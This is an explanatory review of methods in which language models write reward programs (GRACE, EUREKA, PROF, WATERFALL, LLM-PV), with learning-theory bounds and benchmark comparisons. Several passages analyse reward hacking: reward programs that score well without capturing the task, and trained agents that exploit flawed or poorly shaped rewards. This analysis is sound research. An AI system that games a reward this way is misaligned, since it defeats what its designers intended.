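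The resulting program for the one-legged Hopper is a list of bonuses and penalties on numbered features. It adds 3 points for each unit that feature 5 is above zero, because that feature is usually positive in expert states, and subtracts 1 point for each unit that any of six other features is above zero. The model found these regularities in the data without information about what any of the features measure.

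The Hopper program also contains an error that readers would miss if they relied on its comments. According to one comment, negative values of features 0 and 1 earn a bonus, but the code adds twice the negative value, which lowers the reward. Other lines penalise positive values, so the program rewards the robot for keeping both features near zero.

GRACE's statistical approach worked less well on the humanoid, which has a much longer state. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model struggles to reason about long arrays of numbers written as text.

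### New failures from a trained agent

A random agent makes only simple mistakes, so a bad program may look perfect on its recordings. Suppose that the only negative states for the key-and-door task come from a random agent that never picked up the key. A program that returns 1.0 whenever no key lies on the grid then separates the two sets perfectly, because the expert is holding the key when the door opens. (Data cleaning would catch this particular mistake, since the expert also holds the key for a while before opening the door.)

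An agent trained on that program will pick up the key and stop. In its third phase, GRACE trains such an agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and adds the agent's trajectories to the negative examples. The faulty program gives high scores to many negative states, so its fitness falls. The mutation prompt given to the language model then includes examples of agents that hold the key and do nothing more, and a better program has to take the door into account.

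Training an agent takes a lot of compute, so GRACE stops after a fixed amount of practice, even if the agent is still learning. Sapora and colleagues ran ten rounds of search and training on the simulated robots, and updated the reward only if its fitness was low on the new trajectories. They skipped these rounds on BabyAI and the phone tasks because they found that the original recordings were enough.

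Like AIRL, the third phase treats every state the agent visits as a negative example, including those in which it succeeds. Once the agent has learned to open the door, some negatives show an open door, and a correct program appears to misclassify them. A neural discriminator can settle at an output of 0.5 on states that both the demonstrator and the agent visit, but a language model that reads those states in a list of mistakes may try to fix code that was right. Updating the reward only when its fitness is low does not remove this risk, because a successful agent lowers the fitness of a correct reward.

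### Rewards that are correct but hard to learn from

A reward program can rank every state correctly and still train an agent poorly. For example, a program that returns 1.0 for an open door and 0 for everything else has perfect ranking accuracy, but an untrained agent seldom gets any reward from it. Shaping fixes this by adding smaller rewards for progress.

The fitness does not encourage shaping, because after data cleaning the states on the way to the goal are negatives, and any reward for them reduces the second term of the formula. GRACE therefore handles shaping with a special mutation. It gives the model whole expert trajectories with the current reward for each state, and asks it to make the reward rise steadily from beginning to end. For the key and the door, the model might add a small reward for approaching the key, more for holding it, and still more for bringing it to the door.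 The ranking stays correct if all of these rewards are below the reward for the open door.

Sapora and colleagues illustrate the step with OpenTwoDoors, a BabyAI task in which the agent must open two doors in order. An agent trained on the first version of the reward got stuck. Over the next three versions, the agent learned faster and ended with a much higher success rate.

They apply the step when a program does well on the recorded states but an agent trained on it does badly. Noticing that the agent does badly requires a measure of success other than the learned reward. The plots for the OpenTwoDoors experiment show how often agents completed the task, which a benchmark reports automatically. Without a benchmark, a person could watch a few attempts. The claim that GRACE needs only demonstrations is therefore true of the search but somewhat overstated for this step.

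### EUREKA and a known task score

Language models were writing reward programs before GRACE, but with other kinds of feedback. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automates the trial and error of designing rewards by hand. In a survey the paper cites as motivation, 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were less than optimal.

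GPT-4 receives a written task description and the environment's source code, with any reward code removed. It writes 16 reward programs, and an agent trains on each. The benchmark's task score, F, measures how well each agent did. The best program goes back to GPT-4 with a summary of its training, and GPT-4 writes 16 new versions. A run consists of five iterations, and Ma and colleagues did five runs per task, which produced up to 400 programs.

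The training summary, called reward reflection, lists the value of each reward component and of the task score at several points during training. Every EUREKA program therefore has to return its components separately, such as one term for distance and another for rotation. If the distance term hardly changes during training, GPT-4 can tell that the agent is not learning from it and can rescale or replace it. A single final score would show that the program was poor, but not which part to change.

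Ma and colleagues tested EUREKA on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Its rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The comparison favours EUREKA in one respect, because EUREKA selects its programs using the same score that is used to compare them with the human rewards. But Ma and colleagues kept training settings that earlier researchers had tuned for the human rewards.

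EUREKA and GRACE solve different problems. EUREKA needs a function that checks whether an agent has succeeded, and finds a reward that is easier to learn from. In the key-and-door example, that function would check whether the door is open, which GRACE has to infer. EUREKA also needs a training run for each candidate reward. According to the 2026 survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a later system called CARD avoids training at every iteration by giving the language model feedback on trajectories.

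### PROF and a fixed set of recordings

Sometimes an agent cannot practise because the robot is expensive or the task is dangerous. Offline imitation learning trains a policy only from existing recordings. The data are a few demonstrations and many recordings of mixed quality without reward labels. A reward function can label every step in the recordings, and an offline reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on them.

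*PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the whole reward function. GPT-4o receives a description of the task, the meaning of each number in the state and action, and general advice on reward design, then writes five programs. PROF ranks these programs using a single expert demonstration, on the principle that the expert should receive a higher reward than anyone else.

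The ranking uses the total reward that a program gives to whole trajectories. PROF first makes 10,000 noisy copies of the demonstration by adding small random errors to its states and actions. The last step stays as it was, because noise there could turn a success into a failure. Each program then gets a dominance score:

S = ½ × (share of recordings that earn at most λ + share of noisy copies that earn less than λ)

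When the expert's total reward is positive, the threshold λ is 1% above it. The margin allows for other expert trajectories that the recordings may include. A program scores 0.925 if it assigns totals below the threshold to 95% of the recordings and 90% of the noisy copies.

PROF improves the programs by showing the language model the ones with the highest and lowest scores. The model explains why one is better, turns the explanation into suggestions, and uses them to rewrite the better program. This technique is called TextGrad because the suggestions act as the gradient. Each round produces five new programs. Sun and colleagues ran one round for simulated walking and running robots and two for harder tasks, so they considered 10 or 15 programs per task, compared with 2,000 for GRACE.

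The resulting rewards did well on D4RL, a standard collection of offline recordings. Sun and colleagues trained policies with the same offline algorithm on PROF's rewards, on the benchmark's own rewards, and on the rewards from two earlier methods. OTR rewards a trajectory for matching the demonstration as a whole, and SEABO rewards each step for being close to the nearest expert step. The table gives total normalised scores:

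| Source of the rewards | Nine locomotion datasets | Six maze datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 692.4 | 378.0 |
| OTR | 675.8 | 384.0 |
| SEABO | 713.3 | 400.8 |
| PROF | 724.8 | 409.4 |

PROF leads SEABO by about 2% in both columns and was the best method on five of the nine locomotion datasets. The gap was larger on Adroit, a set of robot-hand tasks, where PROF improved on the benchmark's rewards by 102.3% and SEABO by 52.2%. For each group of tasks, Sun and colleagues report results from the number of rounds that worked best. This slightly inflates the totals, but PROF also beat SEABO on locomotion with two rounds.

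More rounds made the results worse. Sun and colleagues suggest that the extra rounds add little information and encourage reward hacking, meaning programs that raise the score without describing the task any better. The formula allows this. For example, a program could give a reward of 1 for every step, whatever happens. The noisy copies are as long as the demonstration, so they get the same total reward as the expert and stay below the threshold. If no recording is longer than the demonstration, this useless program gets a perfect score of 1.0.

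PROF works despite this because its candidate programs are sensible from the start. The prompt for a robot called Half Cheetah already supplies most of the reward function. It states that the goal is to run forward as fast as possible, and that moving forward earns a positive reward and moving backward a negative one. The demonstration helps to choose among programs that already reward the right goal, whereas GRACE has to infer the goal from the demonstrations.

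The same difference shows in the Hopper program that GRACE produced, which gives a large bonus for "feature 5". PROF's prompt for Hopper describes this feature as the forward speed of the torso. A language model given that description can write a reasonable reward at once, but GRACE didn't have it and had to compare thousands of numbers to arrive at a similar term. According to the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), writing rewards as programs moves much of the difficulty into dividing up the task, designing features and getting reliable access to the state, and the code can be precise and still reward the wrong behaviour if the available variables leave out something important.

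### Doing without demonstrations

Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues (2026) argue in *WATERFALL* that GRACE avoids success rates but still gets help from its demonstrations, because expert trajectories also tell the system what the task is. Their example is a robot exploring a room where an object is hidden in a closed drawer. Until the robot opens the drawer, it has no evidence that the object exists, so a reward based on someone else's recording of the object uses information the robot doesn't have.

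In WATERFALL, a vision-language model writes ten reward programs given only the format of the observations and actions, and a separate agent trains on each program. At intervals, the agents enter a tournament of up to five rounds, which pairs agents with similar records. Another model compares video frames from each pair and judges which agent is doing better. Depending on the results, the system keeps, drops or rewrites each program, and a rewrite may borrow from the leading programs. Triantafyllidis and colleagues report better results than several earlier methods, including EUREKA, especially where the agent sees only part of its surroundings, but they did not test GRACE.

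The drawback is that the judge has to guess what the agent should be doing. Triantafyllidis and colleagues acknowledge that its judgements rest on what the model learned in training and that the same behaviour can fit several goals. If a video shows an agent carrying a key to a door and opening it, a judge will probably approve, even if the owner of the room wanted the door to stay locked, because the video doesn't show what the owner wanted. An expert's recordings would at least show the door still locked at the end.

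## Why a short program can be learned from few examples

The methods described so far keep a program if it scores a small set of recordings correctly. That alone is weak evidence that the program is right, because a lookup table of the recorded states would also score them correctly but be useless in a new maze. The standard argument from learning theory for trusting a short program more is that there are relatively few short programs, so a wrong one is unlikely to fit the data by luck. The argument is sound, but it cannot by itself explain success with eight demonstrations.

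### Counting the programs

The argument applies to yes-or-no labels. A threshold turns a program's rewards into such labels. For example, a state could be labeled an expert state if its reward is above 0.5. The program's error is the share of new states it labels wrongly.

A program with an error rate above 10% labels all m independent examples correctly with probability below 0.9^m, which is about 1 in 38,000 for 100 examples. For an error rate above ε, the probability is at most e^(−εm).

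A single bad program is therefore easy to catch, but a search has many to choose from, and one of them may get lucky. There are at most |Σ|^L programs of L symbols, where |Σ| is the number of symbols in the alphabet Σ. The chance that at least one bad program fits all the examples is at most the number of programs times the chance for each:

|Σ|^L · e^(−εm)

Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives [L log|Σ| + log(1/δ)] / m, with natural logarithms. Nobody knows the right length in advance, so the full argument divides δ among all possible lengths, with smaller shares for longer programs. This adds a small term. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, state the result as

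error ≤ [ L log|Σ| + log(2L²/δ) ] / m

This holds with probability at least 1 − δ for a program of length L that labels all m examples correctly. The formula does not depend on the size of the state, so a grid with 192 integers needs no more examples than one with 12.

The number of examples needed still grows quickly with program length. The table shows how many would guarantee an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). The programs use an alphabet of 64 tokens, which is small for real Python because every name and number has to be one of them.

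| What the search has to find | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Three codes in an otherwise finished program (363 possibilities) | 89 |
| The six-line key-and-door function (about 70 tokens) | 3,000 |
| A program of 300 tokens | 12,600 |
| A network with 29,501 weights of 32 bits each | 6.5 million |

For the 300-token program, L log|Σ| is 300 × 4.16 = 1,248. Adding the other term, 15, gives 1,263, and dividing by 0.1 gives about 12,600 examples. The first row shows how much an engineer's sketch can reduce the number of examples needed. The last row applies the same counting argument to a small neural reward model. Networks often learn from far fewer examples than such counts suggest, so this row shows how crude the method is, not how many examples networks need.

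Shortness alone does not explain why GRACE succeeded with eight demonstrations. Eight is far fewer than 12,600 examples, and 300 tokens is a small allowance for a program. The BabyAI and phone programs that Sapora and colleagues print run to well over 100 lines.

### Likely programs instead of short ones

Counting treats every string of 300 tokens as equally plausible, although nearly all of them are gibberish that would not run. A programmer would bet heavily on a few. The theory allows for such bets through a prior, which is a probability assigned to each program before anyone looks at the data. Instead of dividing δ equally among programs of the same length, one gives each program a share in proportion to its prior probability p. The same calculation then gives

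error ≤ [ log(1/p) + log(1/δ) ] / m

McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, gives a related formula that also covers programs with some mistakes on the data, but it includes a square root that makes the bound looser. He describes log(1/p) as the program's description length. More common phrases get shorter codes, so a long but predictable program can have a short description. The guarantee holds for any prior, though a poor one weakens it, and it holds even if the search examined only some of the programs.

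If a program has a prior probability of 2^−30, or about one in a billion, log(1/p) is 20.8 and log(1/δ) is 3.0. Dividing their sum by 0.1 gives about 240 examples, however many tokens the program contains.

A language model is a natural source of such a prior, since it assigns a probability to any text, including code. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, tried this with prompts, the short texts that tell an image classifier what each class looks like. With a language model as the prior, they guaranteed an error of at most 32% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This was within six percentage points of the actual error. Earlier guarantees for networks on ImageNet, without a prior fitted to the data, were 93% or worse. This is good evidence that a language model's probabilities can make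 such a bound much tighter, at least when there is a great deal of data, as in ImageNet.

The guarantees are weaker with little data. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, found that with fewer than about 1,000 examples, a general-purpose language-model prior gives useless guarantees, such as an error of at most 100%. The guarantees improved when they first gave the model a description of the task. For detecting hate speech, the model then assigned the prompt "Is this hate speech?" a probability of about 2^−25. With 160 examples, this guaranteed an error of at most 47%, while the measured error was 11%.

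These figures suggest that 2^−30 is optimistic for a whole program. It is roughly the probability of a four-word question from a model that already knows the topic. A 300-token program would reach it only if the model predicted each token with about 93% probability on average. At one bit per token, which means an average probability of one half, the program would need about 2,100 examples. (The true figure may be lower, because many differently written programs compute the same reward and their probabilities add up.)

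Eight examples are too few to guarantee an error below 10%, whatever the prior. Even if somebody had written a single program before seeing any data, so that p = 1, labeling all eight correctly would guarantee only an error below log(20)/8, or 37%. Guaranteeing 10% takes at least 30 examples. These guarantees describe the worst case, and a program may be much more accurate than its guarantee.

### From labelled examples to demonstrations

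Even the version with a prior does not strictly apply to reward programs, because it assumes independent examples. In GRACE's BabyAI experiments, eight demonstrations provide only eight positive examples, one final state each. These are close to independent because each comes from a different layout. Eight random attempts of 100 steps each give 800 negative states, but these are far from independent because neighbouring states differ by one move. If a program wrongly rewards the agent for standing near a blue key, it may fail on dozens of states in an attempt that has a blue key and on none in an attempt without one. The effective number of negative examples may therefore be closer to eight than to 800.

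GRACE also reuses the same recordings in every generation of its search. The bound still holds if the prior is fixed in advance, because it covers all programs at once, but p must then be the probability that the model writes the final program without seeing any recordings. That probability could be tiny for a program full of details taken from them. After many rounds of correction the model is much more likely to write the program, but the formula cannot use this higher probability, because the corrections came from the examples meant to test the program. When Madras and colleagues tune the prior on data, their theorem likewise counts only the examples not used for tuning.

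The bound also applies only to new states from the same source as the recorded ones, whereas a trained agent seeks out whatever states the program rewards. A program with a 1% error on recorded states could still be a bad reward function if the agent can easily reach the states it gets wrong.

A simpler way to check a program is to test it on trajectories not used in the search. Sapora and colleagues collected about 500 expert trajectories and 500 random ones for each BabyAI task and used at most 16 of them for learning. If a program labels 490 new final states correctly, its error on such states is below about 0.6% with 95% confidence, regardless of its length or how it was found. Programs learned from eight demonstrations reached perfect accuracy on the held-out trajectories. Someone with only eight demonstrations might find the same program but could not check it this way, because the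 test requires hundreds more trajectories.

Sapora and colleagues suggest that the language model's prior knowledge explains why so few demonstrations were enough. They did not test this separately, for example by repeating the search with a model that had not been trained on similar code.

### Proposing programs and checking them

Singhal and colleagues tested the idea on ordinary labelled examples, where the theory does apply. "ERM" in their title stands for empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the candidate with the fewest mistakes on the data. Their method, LLM-PV (for "propose and verify"), has four steps:

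1. Split 200 labelled examples into two halves.
2. Show the first half to a language model and ask for a concise Python function that produces the labels. Do this up to five times.
3. Discard any program that does not run or that repeats an earlier one.
4. Run the others on the second half and keep the one with the fewest mistakes.

The model gets no information about the second half, so those 100 examples are used only to choose among five programs, and log 5 = 1.6 replaces the 1,248 in the earlier calculation. If the chosen program makes no mistakes on them, its error is at most (log 5 + log 20)/100, or 4.6%, with 95% confidence.

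The theorem in the paper also covers programs that make some mistakes. Let p_ε be the probability that a single proposal has an error of at most ε. If the number of tries k is at least about log(2/δ)/p_ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen program satisfies

error ≤ ε + 2 √( log(4k/δ) / (2m) )

where m is the number of examples in the second half. An exhaustive search would need up to |Σ|^L tries, but this method needs only a few times 1/p_ε. The language model does not have to be reliable, as long as it occasionally proposes a good program. For the settings in the experiments, however, the theorem promises little. With five tries and 100 examples, the second term alone is 35%, and five tries are enough only if more than half of the proposals are good.

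### Parity, where networks fail

Parity is the clearest example of the contrast between programs and networks. In one version, each example is a string of 100 random bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones in ten secret positions is odd or even. The program that computes the label is one line of code plus a list of the ten positions.

There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten positions out of 100. A wrong choice gives the right label half the time, so each new example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices. By this count, 49 examples are enough to identify the right positions with 95% confidence, if the learner already knows the rule is a parity.

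Gradient descent has great difficulty with the same problem because there is no partial credit. Somebody who knows nine of the ten positions still predicts the label no better than a coin toss, so small adjustments to a network have almost nothing to guide them. Singhal and colleagues prove a lower bound for a simplified form of gradient training that changes one weight at a time and stores each gradient in b bits. To get the error down to 25%, it needs a number of fresh examples on the order of

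√N / 2^b

where N is the number of possible sets of positions. Galanti (2026), in *Revisiting ERM in the LLM Era*, an account by one of the paper's authors, summarises the contrast for k secret positions among n bits. Programs need about k log n examples, while gradient training needs about n^(k/2).

That summary leaves out the factor 2^b. For ten positions among 100, √N is about 4 million, but the fine-tuning experiments used 16-bit numbers, and dividing by 2^16 leaves only about 63. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the networks in the experiments failed, and the experiments have to be judged on their own.

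Singhal and colleagues trained a transformer (the type of network behind language models) with 75 million weights on 100,000 examples of ten-position parity. It learned almost all the training labels but labeled only 50.7% of new examples correctly. LLM-PV failed with 10 examples and found the exact rule with 100, which fits the estimate of 49 examples.

The parity result shows that some rules are easy to learn as programs and very hard to learn by gradient descent, but few rewards are likely to be like parity. In the key-and-door task, for example, the door's status predicts the label by itself, so a network gets useful feedback as soon as its output depends somewhat on that status.

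### Results on other rules

The other tasks included recognising palindromes, balanced brackets and 100-digit prime numbers. The table shows the percentage of new inputs labelled correctly after 200 examples, where guessing gives about 50%. For training from scratch, it uses the best of three transformers with one to two billion weights. XGBoost is a widely used method based on decision trees. In the last three columns, GPT-5 either labels each new input itself or writes a program to do it, and "tools" means it can run code while it works.

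| Task | Transformer | XGBoost | GPT-5 gives labels (tools) | GPT-5 writes program (no tools) | GPT-5 writes program (tools) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-position parity | 51.3 | 49.3 | 79.0 | 50.4 | 100 |
| Palindromes | 51.6 | 83.6 | 91.0 | 50.0 | 100 |
| Balanced brackets | 51.5 | 49.7 | 59.0 | 79.9 | 100 |
| Prime numbers | 58.8 | 61.8 | 62.0 | 52.9 | 100 |
| Prime after adding 47 | 56.0 | 59.3 | 56.0 | 64.0 | 80.6 |
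| Parity of SHA-256 | 51.0 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 50.2 | 50.1 |

With tools, GPT-5's programs scored 100% on ten of the 13 tasks. Fine-tuning already trained language models hardly helped on parity, even though Singhal and colleagues chose the fine-tuning settings by their test results, which favours that baseline. Asking GPT-5 for labels worked less well than asking it for a program on every task in the table except the last, where neither worked. (The comparison is approximate, because GPT-5 labelled only 100 test inputs, while the programs had 10,000.)

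Programs also worked on longer inputs. After learning from strings of 10 symbols, LLM-PV kept perfect accuracy on strings of 100 for three-position parity and for finding a fixed pattern, because a loop works at any length. The trained transformers' accuracy fell to near chance.

These successes depended on a strong model that could run code. Without tools, GPT-5 solved only the simplest task, the parity of the whole string. Three open-weight models of about 30 billion weights, also without tools, were near chance on most tasks. Two of them solved only whole-string parity, and the third solved nothing. On ten-position parity, GPT-5 with tools found the positions by treating the examples as a system of equations and solving it. Its training may have suggested that the rule was a parity, but it could learn which ten positions mattered only from the examples.

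A short program can be easy to verify but practically impossible to find, as the failure on SHA-256 shows. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits, and the label was the parity of those bits. The rule is short to write because Python's standard library includes SHA-256, although Galanti attributes the failure to the lack of a short structure that the method could exploit. If the model had proposed that program, checking it against the 100 validation examples would have confirmed it at once. But the examples contain no clue that SHA-256 produced the labels, so the model had no basis for proposing it.

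The shifted prime numbers are a milder case of the same problem. GPT-5 found the exact rule for primes, but adding a hidden 47 lowered its accuracy to 80.6%. The ordinary rules in these experiments are textbook exercises that probably appeared many times in a language model's training data, so the results are weaker evidence about rules that nobody has written down before.

On ordinary tables of data, programs had no clear advantage. Singhal and colleagues used five datasets, on subjects including incomes, mushrooms and health indicators, with 100 examples for training and 100 for validation. They rescaled the numbers so that the language model would not recognise the data. LLM-PV did best on mushrooms, with 72.2% against 70.8% for the next method, and trailed the best method by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points on the other four datasets. In such data, many factors each have a small influence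 on the label, so there may be no short rule to find.

### Which rewards have short programs

A reward is a good candidate for a short program if its success condition depends on things the state already represents explicitly, such as whether a door is open in MiniGrid. Benchmark tasks are especially favourable because someone has already written their success conditions as code. Programs may therefore look better on benchmarks than they would on tasks for which no one has written a reward.

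The format of the state matters as much as the simplicity of the goal. Setting a timer on a phone is a simple goal, but the program Sapora and colleagues print for it has more than 200 lines. Much of it handles the different ways the clock app can display a duration, such as "1h 05m 20s" or "5 minutes 0 seconds". Even at five tokens per line, the length bound would require about 42,000 examples, but the search had at most 12 demonstrations of this task. The prior helps here because code for reading times and durations is common, so a language model can write it with little guidance from the data.

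Unusual preferences are harder, even if they are short. Suppose the owner of the room wants the door open only while the blue key lies in the top left corner. The rule fits in two lines, but a language model would be unlikely to propose it unless the demonstrations made the pattern obvious, and with eight of them a more ordinary rule would probably fit too. (A preference for simple or familiar rules also cannot tell whether the expert was acting rationally.)

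Rewards that depend on many finely tuned numbers are also poor candidates. If all values are equally likely beforehand, each constant that must be right to three digits adds log(1000)/0.1, or about 69, to the number of examples needed for an error of 10%. A reward for a natural-looking walk may combine dozens of joint angles and speeds using such constants. It would resemble the tables of incomes and health indicators more than parity, and a program would have no obvious advantage over a network in representing it.

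## Measured comparisons with neural reward models

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on grid mazes, simulated robots and a phone's clock app. In the mazes, agents trained on GRACE's reward programs succeeded far more often than agents trained with GAIL. On the robots, programs and neural reward models did about equally well, except on the humanoid, where the neural models did better. The difference was largest in the mazes, but those results are also the hardest to interpret because the programs and the networks received different inputs. Older studies of readable, tree-shaped rewards offer a cleaner comparison, and in most of their tests these rewards did slightly worse than neural ones.

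### Accuracy on new mazes

BabyAI creates a new layout for every attempt. Sapora and colleagues used 20 of its tasks, called levels, and took their demonstrations from a bot that solves the levels optimally. They designed three of the levels themselves, so that these could not have been in the language model's training data. In PlaceBetween, the agent has to put an object between two others. In OpenMatchingDoor, it has to find a key and open the door of the same colour. In SortColors, a red ball and a blue ball start in the wrong rooms and the agent has to swap them.

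The first test measured accuracy on held-out trajectories. The table gives the average over the 20 levels for different numbers of demonstrations and random trajectories:

| Random trajectories | 1 demonstration | 2 demonstrations | 4 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

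All of these programs had already reached the maximum fitness on their own training trajectories, so with a single demonstration, the search found programs that fitted the training set but often failed on new mazes. If accuracy means the share of expert and negative states that a program ranks in the right order, guessing would give 0.5, and an average between 0.46 and 0.61 is hardly better than chance. Sapora and colleagues call the one-demonstration results "non-trivial", which seems too strong.

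Extra demonstrations helped much more than extra random trajectories. With eight random trajectories, going from one demonstration to eight raised accuracy from 0.59 to 1.00. With eight demonstrations, going from one random trajectory to eight raised it only from 0.95 to 1.00. This makes sense, because each demonstration contributes just one expert state. (With four demonstrations, accuracy was lower with eight random trajectories than with one, but a difference of 0.05 may be noise.)

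### Success rates of trained agents

Sapora and colleagues then trained agents on the programs and measured how often they completed each level. For comparison, they trained agents with GAIL, using 2,000 demonstrations per level, and on the ground-truth reward. All the agents had the same architecture and training settings, and each practised for 10 million steps. The table shows a selection of the results:

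| Level | Ground-truth reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBallNoDist | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GoToRedBallGrey | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| GoToRedBall | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| OpenTwoDoors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| OpenDoorLoc | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| GoToDoor | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Pickup | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| OpenMatchingDoor (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
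| PlaceBetween (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| SortColors (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of all 20 levels | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Multi-task | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

GRACE did better than GAIL on 16 levels and tied on the other four. Its lead was larger in the multi-task test, where one program had to reward the goal given in the instruction, and GRACE scored 0.92 against GAIL's 0.31. The ground-truth reward scored 0.95 there, well above its average of 0.68 on single levels, so the multi-task set probably leaves out the hardest levels.

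GRACE came within 0.08 of the ground-truth reward on 16 levels and did much better on three, including OpenDoorLoc. A learned reward can outperform the true one, which rewards only success, because a program can also reward progress. Sapora and colleagues report a single figure per level with no spread, so small differences mean little.

The new levels were meant to guard against the possibility that the language model already knew the tasks. Two of them are uninformative because even agents trained on the ground-truth reward almost never succeeded. On OpenMatchingDoor, the only unfamiliar task that an agent could learn, agents succeeded 79% of the time with the ground-truth reward and 35% with GRACE's. One level is weak evidence, and GRACE still did better than GAIL there, but GRACE fell further behind the ground-truth reward on this level than on any other.

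### Why a perfect ranking can train a poor policy

With eight demonstrations and eight random trajectories, the programs had an average accuracy of 1.00, but the trained agents succeeded 71% of the time. Part of the gap comes from levels, such as SortColors, that the agents could not learn from any reward. The rest arises because ranking accuracy compares states one at a time, while training a policy depends on the sum of the rewards over a whole attempt.

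On OpenTwoDoors, the agent got stuck with the first version of the program, which Sapora and colleagues describe as correct but unshaped. But a lack of shaping can't be the whole explanation, since the ground-truth reward is also unshaped and agents trained on it reached 1.00 within the same 10 million steps.

The first version may have rewarded partial progress too generously. Suppose a program pays 0.5 on every step while only the first door is open and 1.0 when both are open. An attempt lasts at most 100 steps and ends on success. An agent that opens the first door at step 10 and the second at step 20 collects

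10 × 0.5 + 1.0 = 6

An agent that opens the first door at step 10 and then waits collects

91 × 0.5 = 45.5

The program ranks success above every other state, so its ranking accuracy is 1.0, but it teaches the agent to wait. (There is another possible cause. Sapora and colleagues mention that GRACE often proposed programs for this level that ignored the order of the doors.)

The BabyAI program described earlier avoids this problem by giving a reward of 100 for success. An agent that waits one cell away from the target receives 0.5 per step, or at most 50 in an attempt, so it always gets more reward by finishing. Ranking accuracy would be the same if the success reward were 1 instead of 100.

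The 1.00 success rate on OpenTwoDoors presumably comes from a reshaped version of the program. That makes the comparison with GAIL's 0.37 less fair, since nobody revised GAIL's reward after seeing its agent fail.

### Four simulated robots

For the robot experiments, Sapora and colleagues used four tasks from MuJoCo, a standard set of physics simulations. They ran GRACE with GPT-4o and with the smaller Qwen3-Coder-30B, and compared it with GAIL and AIRL. The table gives average returns and standard deviations over five runs:

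| Robot | Ground-truth reward | GRACE (GPT-4o) | GRACE (Qwen3) | GAIL, 10 demonstrations | GAIL, 200 | AIRL, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2212 ± 54 | 2143 ± 80 | 2106 ± 76 | 1902 ± 183 | 2056 ± 92 | 2028 ± 82 |
| Walker | 2675 ± 292 | 2072 ± 576 | 2229 ± 600 | 790 ± 90 | 1982 ± 101 | 2108 ± 293 |
| Ant | 6239 ± 237 | 5707 ± 210 | 6085 ± 804 | 3871 ± 408 | 5521 ± 674 | 4308 ± 306 |
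| Humanoid | 6455 ± 302 | 5809 ± 106 | 5921 ± 301 | 4772 ± 251 | 6521 ± 337 | 6512 ± 291 |

Many of these differences are small compared with the spread. On Walker, GRACE's two averages fall on either side of AIRL's, and their standard deviations are close to 600. Excluding GAIL with ten demonstrations, only two results stand out: GRACE did much better than AIRL on Ant, and both neural methods beat GRACE on Humanoid by about 600 points or more. Humanoid is a clear exception to Sapora and colleagues' claim that GRACE consistently matches or outperforms the baselines on all tasks, and they acknowledge elsewhere that the method struggles with it.

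The choice of language model made little difference. The smaller model had the higher average on three of the four robots, but the difference was always within the spread.

GAIL did much worse when given only ten demonstrations, especially on Walker, where its return fell from 1982 to 790. These results appear in a version of the paper that Sapora and colleagues dated January 2026, but not in the one published at the ICLR conference. They don't state in either version how many demonstrations GRACE used on the robots, only that it used less training data than the baselines, so the size of any saving on these tasks is unknown. If GRACE also used about ten, GAIL's drop would be strong evidence in favour of programs.

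### Three tasks in a clock app

For the phone experiments, Sapora and colleagues used recordings of people operating Android's Clock app. They had 12 demonstrations of setting a timer, 8 of pausing a stopwatch and 8 of running one, and kept a fifth for testing. The programs reached an accuracy of 1.0. This was a fairly easy test, because the negative trajectories came from other apps, such as Calculator and Settings. A program that merely recognised the Clock app would separate most of the examples, although the timer program they print also checks the time entered.

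Sapora and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards and on the ground-truth reward, in a simulator called AndroidWorld. Over 200,000 steps of training, average success on the three tasks stayed between 0.68 and 0.72 with both kinds of reward. The agents started from a vision-language model with three billion weights, which evidently could already succeed most of the time. Training changed the success rate by at most four percentage points, even with the ground-truth reward, so an agent that learned nothing would have ended up close to the others. The experiment shows that a program can serve as a reward on a real phone interface without doing obvious harm, but it hardly tests how good the reward is, and it includes no neural reward model.

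### What differed besides the format of the reward

On BabyAI, the programs read the symbolic grid, which represents a red ball as a pair of integers. GAIL's reward model, a fine-tuned vision-language model, had to recognise the ball in an image.

GAIL's scores on three levels where the agent must go to a red ball suggest that its learned reward did not reliably distinguish the ball from other objects. GAIL's agent always succeeded when the room contained no other objects, but succeeded 77% of the time when the other objects were grey and 35% of the time when they could have any colour. The program avoided this problem because it only had to compare two integers. The agent's perception doesn't explain the drop, since the same kind of agent scored at least 0.97 on all three levels with the ground-truth reward.

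GAIL also had less data than 2,000 full demonstrations would provide. It normally learns from every step of a demonstration, but here, like GRACE, it learned only from the last state of each one. This gave it 2,000 positive images, which is not many for fine-tuning a network with half a billion weights. GRACE also had only eight positive states for its fitness, but its language model could read whole trajectories in the prompts.

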